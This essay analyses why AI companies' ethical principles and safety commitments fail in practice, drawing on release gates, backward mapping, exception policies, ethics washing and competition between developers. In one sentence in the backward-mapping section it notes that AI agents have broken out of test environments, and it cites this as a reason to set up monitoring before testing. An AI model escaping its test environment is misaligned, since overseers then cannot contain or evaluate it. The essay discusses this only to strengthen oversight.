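A company has to settle many details before a principle reaches an engineer. AstraZeneca's staff spent "countless meetings" on which systems the rules should cover. They eventually gave up on a precise definition of AI and instead described the relevant systems with examples. They sorted systems into low, medium and high risk, with more demanding rules for the riskier ones. Mökander and colleagues also argue that systems bought from suppliers should meet the same requirements as systems built in-house, because otherwise a manager could avoid the rules by outsourcing a risky project.

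Three of the five people who wrote this account worked at AstraZeneca and had helped to run the programme, so they had reason to see it favourably. They admit they don't know how to measure success. Fairness scores are hard to construct, and counting procedures encourages box-ticking. They suggest using measurements mainly to start discussions about design, which is sensible for staff but gives outsiders no way to tell whether the programme worked. Drug companies also had long experience with sensitive data and strict regulation, whereas a young software company may have few procedures worth building on.

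### Staff who know the daily work

Even well-fitting written procedures don't cover cases that nobody foresaw. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied how staff dealt with such cases in laboratory safety at an American research university, which had introduced a management system for environmental, health and safety rules. The university's scientists were used to running their own laboratories, and general rules could not cover everything that happened in them.

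Besides inspecting and reporting, some safety staff learned how the laboratories worked, talked to people at every level, and found ways to meet the purpose of a rule without stopping the research. Huising and Silbey call this relational regulation. These staff expected the gap between rules and practice to persist and aimed to keep it within safe limits, which took continual attention because the experiments and the people kept changing.

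At the hiring company, a specialist who works this way would spend time with engineers, salespeople and customers. They would probably discover that recruiters phone only the first 20 people on a shortlist, and could get engineers to test the order of the list as well as who is on it. A specialist who only checked completed forms would see that the tool had passed.

The comparison has limits. Scientists who ignore a safety rule may burn or poison themselves, so they share an interest with the safety staff, whereas an unfair hiring tool does not hurt the engineer who built it. Nobody can spot bias by walking through an office, the way safety staff can spot a chemical stored in the wrong place. The study is also an ethnography of one institution, so it shows how some people made rules work but not how many accidents they prevented. Finally, the method takes many hours, and a specialist with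 eight products to check would have little chance to learn how any of them are used.

### Working backwards from launch day

Richard Elmore showed the same respect for people close to the work in backward mapping, the method of policy design he proposed in 1979. He advised policymakers to start with the specific behaviour at the bottom of the organisation that the policy is supposed to change, instead of starting with a goal and writing instructions for each level below, as they usually do. From there, they would work up through the organisation, asking how each level can affect that behaviour and what it needs to do so.

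Frontier safety frameworks contain commitments similar to "no release before dangerous-capability tests are complete". If an engineer is responsible for launching the model, this commitment holds if the engineer does not start the launch while a test is unfinished.

To keep a commitment to test a model before release, the engineer must know which tests the company requires and whether each has finished on this exact version of the model. A message saying "testing went fine" is not enough, because colleagues may have changed the model since. The engineer must also be able to hold back the release without asking anyone. This would be easier if the release software blocked any version without a signed test record. The engineer would then not have to defend the commitment alone to an impatient manager.

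The testing team has to supply that record. If the tests take ten working days, reading the results takes three, and fixing and retesting one problem takes five, the team needs 18 working days after the last major change to the model. It also needs to hear about later changes and have the authority to declare earlier results out of date. Because agents have broken out of test environments, the team needs monitoring in place before the tests start.

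The product manager sets the schedule. If testing takes 18 working days and the launch is on day 60, engineers must finish the model by day 42. If they finish on day 48, the launch has to move to day 66. If the manager keeps the original date, the testers have only 12 days and will have to leave something out. The manager can affect the engineer's decision most by waiting to announce a launch date until the model is ready for testing.

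| Level | Time | Authority | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release engineer | Almost none on the day | To leave the model unreleased | A signed record for this exact version |
| Testing team | 18 working days after the last major change | To declare tests unfinished or out of date | Notice of every change to the model |
| Product manager | A launch date that moves if the model is late | To postpone the launch but not to shorten the tests | A realistic estimate of how long testing takes |
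| Chief executive and board | Time to hear the testers' objections | To approve any exception in writing | Test results and a list of earlier exceptions |

Most of the requirements in the table fall on people other than the engineer. Training the engineer in ethics would not fix the six missing days. A planner who started from the top might have announced the commitment, told each department to comply, and learned about the missing days in the final two weeks.

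Working through the decisions also exposes gaps in the wording. The commitment requires the company to complete the tests but doesn't specify what it must do if the model fails them. It also doesn't specify whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. This matters because OpenAI has disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after broad internal use. Someone should settle both points when no model is awaiting release.

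Backward mapping can show a chief executive what a commitment requires, but it can't make the chief executive provide it. A planner who starts with what the people doing the work can manage may also weaken the commitment to fit the current schedule. The planner should instead treat the published commitment as fixed and use the exercise to find out what meeting it would require.

### When should anyone be able to make an exception?

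Tighter rules reduce evasion, but they also prevent people from using good judgment. If release software always required a complete record, a manager could not approve a dangerous model without proper checks. The software would also block a harmless update if a test of an unrelated feature had crashed.

Suppose 100 launches reach the gate with a test unfinished. In 90 cases the missing test doesn't matter, and in the other ten it would have revealed a serious problem. A strict rule delays all 100. A careful manager with discretion might approve 80 of the 90 harmless launches and four of the ten dangerous ones, avoiding 20 needless delays for every dangerous launch approved. A manager under pressure to meet deadlines might approve all 90 harmless launches and eight of the dangerous ones, avoiding only about 11 needless delays for each dangerous launch.

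Strict rules make most sense where a mistake would be severe and hard to undo. Twenty delays are well worth accepting to keep a model that helps people make biological weapons off the market, particularly if anyone can download it and the company can't take it back. They may not be worth accepting to prevent one launch of a hiring tool that misreads unusual layouts, since the company can correct the fault within days. For smaller, reversible harms like this, a company can leave more to people who know the product, as the university did with its safety staff.

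A strict rule still leaves room for judgment. If nobody may launch with an unfinished test, a team in a hurry can argue that the test was never required, that the update is too small to count, or that a partial result is complete. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all defended launches with narrow readings of their frameworks. Severe consequences can also put pressure on the testers, as Holden Karnofsky said of Anthropic's old promise to pause. The people who decide what counts as complete therefore need as much independence from the launch as the person who approves it.

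Companies can also make exceptions visible without banning them. The hiring company could require its vice-president to explain each exception in writing, set a date by which engineers must finish the missing test, and send the board a list of exceptions every quarter. One exception in 40 launches would suggest that the vice-president was using judgment. If there were 30, the rule would have little force, and the board should either enforce it or stop telling customers the company has it.

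## Is poor implementation the right explanation?

Release gates and lists of exceptions help a company that wants to keep its principles but implements them badly. Some critics think companies never meant their principles to bind them. Company leaders more often say that they meant their promises but can't keep the costly ones while competitors ignore them. Some social scientists reject the usual assumption that principles come first and practice then falls short.

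These explanations make different predictions and call for different remedies.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor implementation | Results vary between teams and improve with time, staff and authority. | Resources, release gates, clear tasks |
| Insincerity | Promises fail where keeping them would cost the company business, however easy they are to carry out. | Penalties and exposure |
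| Competition | Companies weaken promises after rivals' releases and keep them when rivals must do the same. | Rules that bind every developer |
| Practice worked out on the job | Well-resourced teams with the same principles still differ, depending on their profession and their employer's purpose. | Bringing other people's knowledge into the design |

### Were the principles meant to bind anyone?

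Critics call insincere principles "ethics washing". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined this as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. By that definition, a principle can serve its purpose without changing any product, as long as legislators hold off on regulating.

Metzinger was one of the 52 experts who wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. As Klöver and Fanta recount in *No red lines*, he and a colleague were assigned to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automatic identification by facial recognition. Industry members pushed to delete the phrase "red lines", and the final text contains neither that phrase nor the word "non-negotiable". Half of the experts represented companies or their lobby groups, and only four were specialists in ethics.

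The group had also stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. Metzinger's definition covers delaying the discussion of legislation on purpose, but a tight schedule would explain the delay just as well. The guidelines also didn't prevent regulation permanently, since the EU's AI Act bans some of the practices on Metzinger's list, including social scoring. In an article excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world.

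Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months researching AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made a similar accusation in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies accept voluntary principles, and even mild laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that would restrict or ban a profitable product. While four American cities banned facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that required measures such as bias tests. The Partnership on AI, a group founded by five large technology companies, acknowledged that many experts opposed jailing people on the basis of a risk score alone. Ochigame pointed out that this was an easy concession because none of the major companies in the group sold such scores for pretrial decisions.

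The same article contains evidence that some of the people involved were sincere. Joichi Ito, then the lab's director, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, agreed in a private meeting that AI ethics had become "whitewashing". They said their original intentions had been nobler, though they had an obvious reason to say so. Motives can also differ within one company. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged her fairness research because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems".

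If companies were insincere, they would break promises that are hard to keep. Keeping a promise can be hard because it takes a lot of work or because it could lose the company sales. Testing all 20 occupations takes the hiring company's engineer ten working days but loses no sales if the tool passes. Telling customers that the tool failed takes an hour but could lose a contract. A sincere but overstretched company would skip some of the tests and report any failure it found, whereas an insincere one would run the tests, advertise them and keep any failure to itself.

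The White House scores give some support to both explanations. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only two showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. We would expect this if the companies were insincere, since an empowered team can delay a launch. The eight companies whose models produce audio or images averaged 84% on marking AI-generated content, which takes technical work but probably costs few sales. Companies could earn some of those points by joining an industry standards effort. But none of the 16 met the criterion on helping citizens understand the technology. A company interested only in its reputation should have found that criterion easy to meet, so neglect seems a better explanation. The scores depend on what companies published, so they can't show which explanation is right.

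The survey of product managers has a different limitation. Smith and colleagues group audits with delayed launches as actions that need the company's backing. An audit mainly takes staff and money, while a delay mainly costs revenue, so a company that does neither could be short of staff or unwilling to lose sales.

Some writers define ethics washing only by conduct: advertising ethical commitments without acting on them. This definition makes ethics washing easier to detect, but it describes the gap between principles and practice without explaining it. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset while product roadmaps and release cycles determine the real decisions. A sincere company could also fit that description if it had no release gate.

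Bietti (2019) warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* against the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse it. At the hiring company, a specialist who wants to delay an unfair tool would lose a useful argument if no one took the fairness principle seriously.

### Can one company afford to keep its promise?

The competition explanation accepts that companies may be sincere. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause work on a dangerous model. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one developer, counting both profit and safety. The other developer faces the same choice.

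| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The company continues | 4 | 1 |

The company gets one point more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. More testers or a better internal policy would not change these numbers. A two-point penalty for continuing would, because continuing would then bring 2 or −1, and pausing would be better in either case.

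The result also depends on how much the company cares about safety. If continuing while its rival pauses were worth only 2, the company would pause as long as it trusted the rival to do the same. A believable agreement might then work without a penalty.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026. Companies that would fall behind if they slowed down alone would be expected to propose slowing down together. But an endorsement is easy to give, and an insincere company could give one while expecting nothing to come of it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

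Anthropic then took a potentially more expensive step. It delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delay is evidence against the view that the company's safety statements are only public relations, and against the strongest version of the competition explanation, in which no company slows down until its rivals have to. The strength of this evidence depends on when training would otherwise have started. A two-week delay would be weak evidence, and a delay that Anthropic needed anyway for technical reasons would prove nothing.

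In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps the company has taken towards them. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Willingness is not enough if competition is the main obstacle.

The prediction that companies weaken their promises after rivals' releases is hard to test because rivals release models so often. If they release one important model a month on average, at random times, a policy change on a randomly chosen date has a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of coming within 30 days after a release. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence. A better test would be whether a company relaxes the particular safeguard its rival left out, and whether it restores the safeguard once the rival adopts it. OpenAI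 has promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes because of a competitor, which could provide useful data for this test.

Competition is also a convenient excuse. A company that blames its rivals should be able to name the rival product and estimate the business it would have lost. Some failures don't fit this explanation. Meta, for example, would probably not have lost business to a competitor by forbidding its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

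### Is there a gap to close?

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) of the University of Bath studied AI systems that help to combat human trafficking, because nearly everyone in that field shares a moral purpose, which makes profit and bad faith less obvious explanations for the gap between principles and practice. They interviewed 14 people involved in designing or governing such systems, including people in law enforcement, business, research and support for survivors. The interviewees used many of the same ethical terms but meant different things by them.

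Privacy is the clearest example. One interviewee's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be experiencing exploitation, and its designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. Because being traceable could put users in danger, the designers required no accounts, collected no IP addresses and added a button for leaving quickly. By contrast, an investigator who worked with data from the dark web said that where people are being exploited, "they have no right to privacy", and wanted to use as much personal information as possible to find leads.

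More resources would not necessarily bring these teams closer together, as poor implementation would predict. With a larger budget, the investigator might simply link more data. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's professions and institutions influence what they recognise as an ethical problem in the first place. They describe four points at which a concern can disappear:

- **Perception.** Someone doesn't recognise the concern. Asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, one interviewee replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry".
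- **Judgement.** Something else seems more important. An interviewee in business said that "we still need to drive revenue first".
- **Action.** Someone wants to act but can't, or leaves it to others. One researcher wanted to work closely with a tool's intended users but lacked the money and contacts.
- **Materialisation.** The concern influences a design that nobody finishes, uses or maintains. Some tools fell out of use after staff left.

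The last two are familiar implementation problems, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend familiar remedies, including resources, authority and clear responsibilities. They call the gap "more complex than a linear problem of implementation", but they don't deny that it exists. Their more original point is about perception. A team can't act on a concern that has never occurred to it, and a release gate won't help if the gatekeeper has the same blind spot.

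The study relies on what people said about their work, and the researchers did not observe them at work or interview survivors. With only 14 people in such varied jobs, it is also hard to separate the influence of a person's profession from that of their employer or personality.

Ruster and Davis (2025) argued in *The Gaps that Never Were* that talking about bridging a gap assumes principles and practices are separate and fixed, with work moving in one direction. In three startups they studied, principles and practices were intertwined and changed together. This may be most likely in startups, where the same few people can write the principles and build the product. At a large company, different departments usually do these jobs.

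A principle can change without anyone intending to weaken it, as happened when a Finnish startup tried to put transparency into practice. The startup consulted developers, city governments and members of the public, then created a public register of AI systems used by Helsinki and Amsterdam. Moats writes in *The Narrowing of Values* that, in the process, transparency came to mean organisations reporting information about themselves. Moats considers some narrowing inevitable and suggests asking whether it can be reversed and whether it responds to outsiders' complaints. At the hiring company, that would mean asking whether older applicants could get age added to the fairness test.

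*Responsible AI* (2026) attributes the gap partly to a conceptual error. Companies treat the tension between responsibility and business value as a trade-off they can optimise, when they need to keep managing it. This is a good reason to review the hiring company's 90% requirement from time to time, but the engineers still need a number for the next release.

These arguments work better for principles than for commitments. "Fair" has no settled meaning before someone builds the tool, so people have to work one out. Mistral's promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was already clear, but the company had still not kept it by June 2026. The critics also mainly target the older top-down view of implementation, though Majone and Wildavsky had described policy and practice as shaping each other decades earlier.

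### How far does the comparison with government hold?

In Oakland, researchers could measure the results against a federal agency's goals. An AI company, by contrast, can write, interpret and rewrite its own promise. If the hiring company deletes its fairness test, an outsider could call that either a failure to implement the old policy or the successful adoption of a new one. Customers who relied on the old promise have a strong case for calling it a failure, but they usually can't stop the company from changing the policy.

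A company that makes a voluntary promise doesn't answer to a legislature or electorate for it either. Legislators can question an agency about a failing programme, and voters can eventually replace the legislators. Shareholders can sometimes replace a company's directors, but they may be happy with a broken promise that raises profits. Wang and colleagues found that even when the White House obtained commitments from AI companies in 2023, nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept them.

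Engineers can also leave for a rival more easily than caseworkers can leave for a competing welfare office. This gives some influence to engineers who want more caution, but just as much to those who want faster launches. Departures can weaken a principle even when the policies and budget stay the same. Suppose eight of the hiring company's 20 engineers would insist on a full fairness test. If four of them leave and their replacements would not insist on one, the share falls from 40% to 20%.

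The people who build AI products rarely meet the people those products affect. The officials Lipsky studied met their clients, but few of the people Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed described direct contact with those their systems were meant to help. One interviewee, who advised civil society organisations, said that "the customer of a non-profit project is the donor", not the beneficiary.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that implementation research has long covered more than government agencies. The Oakland programme depended on a private company to hire workers, and the networks Hjern studied crossed organisational boundaries. *Nonprofits for Hire* (1993), by Steven Rathgeb Smith and Lipsky, examined private non-profits that provide public services under government contracts. Unclear goals and too little time can change a policy in public and private organisations alike.

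That reply is convincing about daily work but less convincing about the mandate. A government that hires a contractor still decides what it wants, pays for the service and can end the contract. The comparison is therefore strongest where a law sets the duties, as the EU's AI Act does, and weakest where a company has only its own principles to follow. California's SB 53, which enforces frameworks that companies write themselves, falls between the two.
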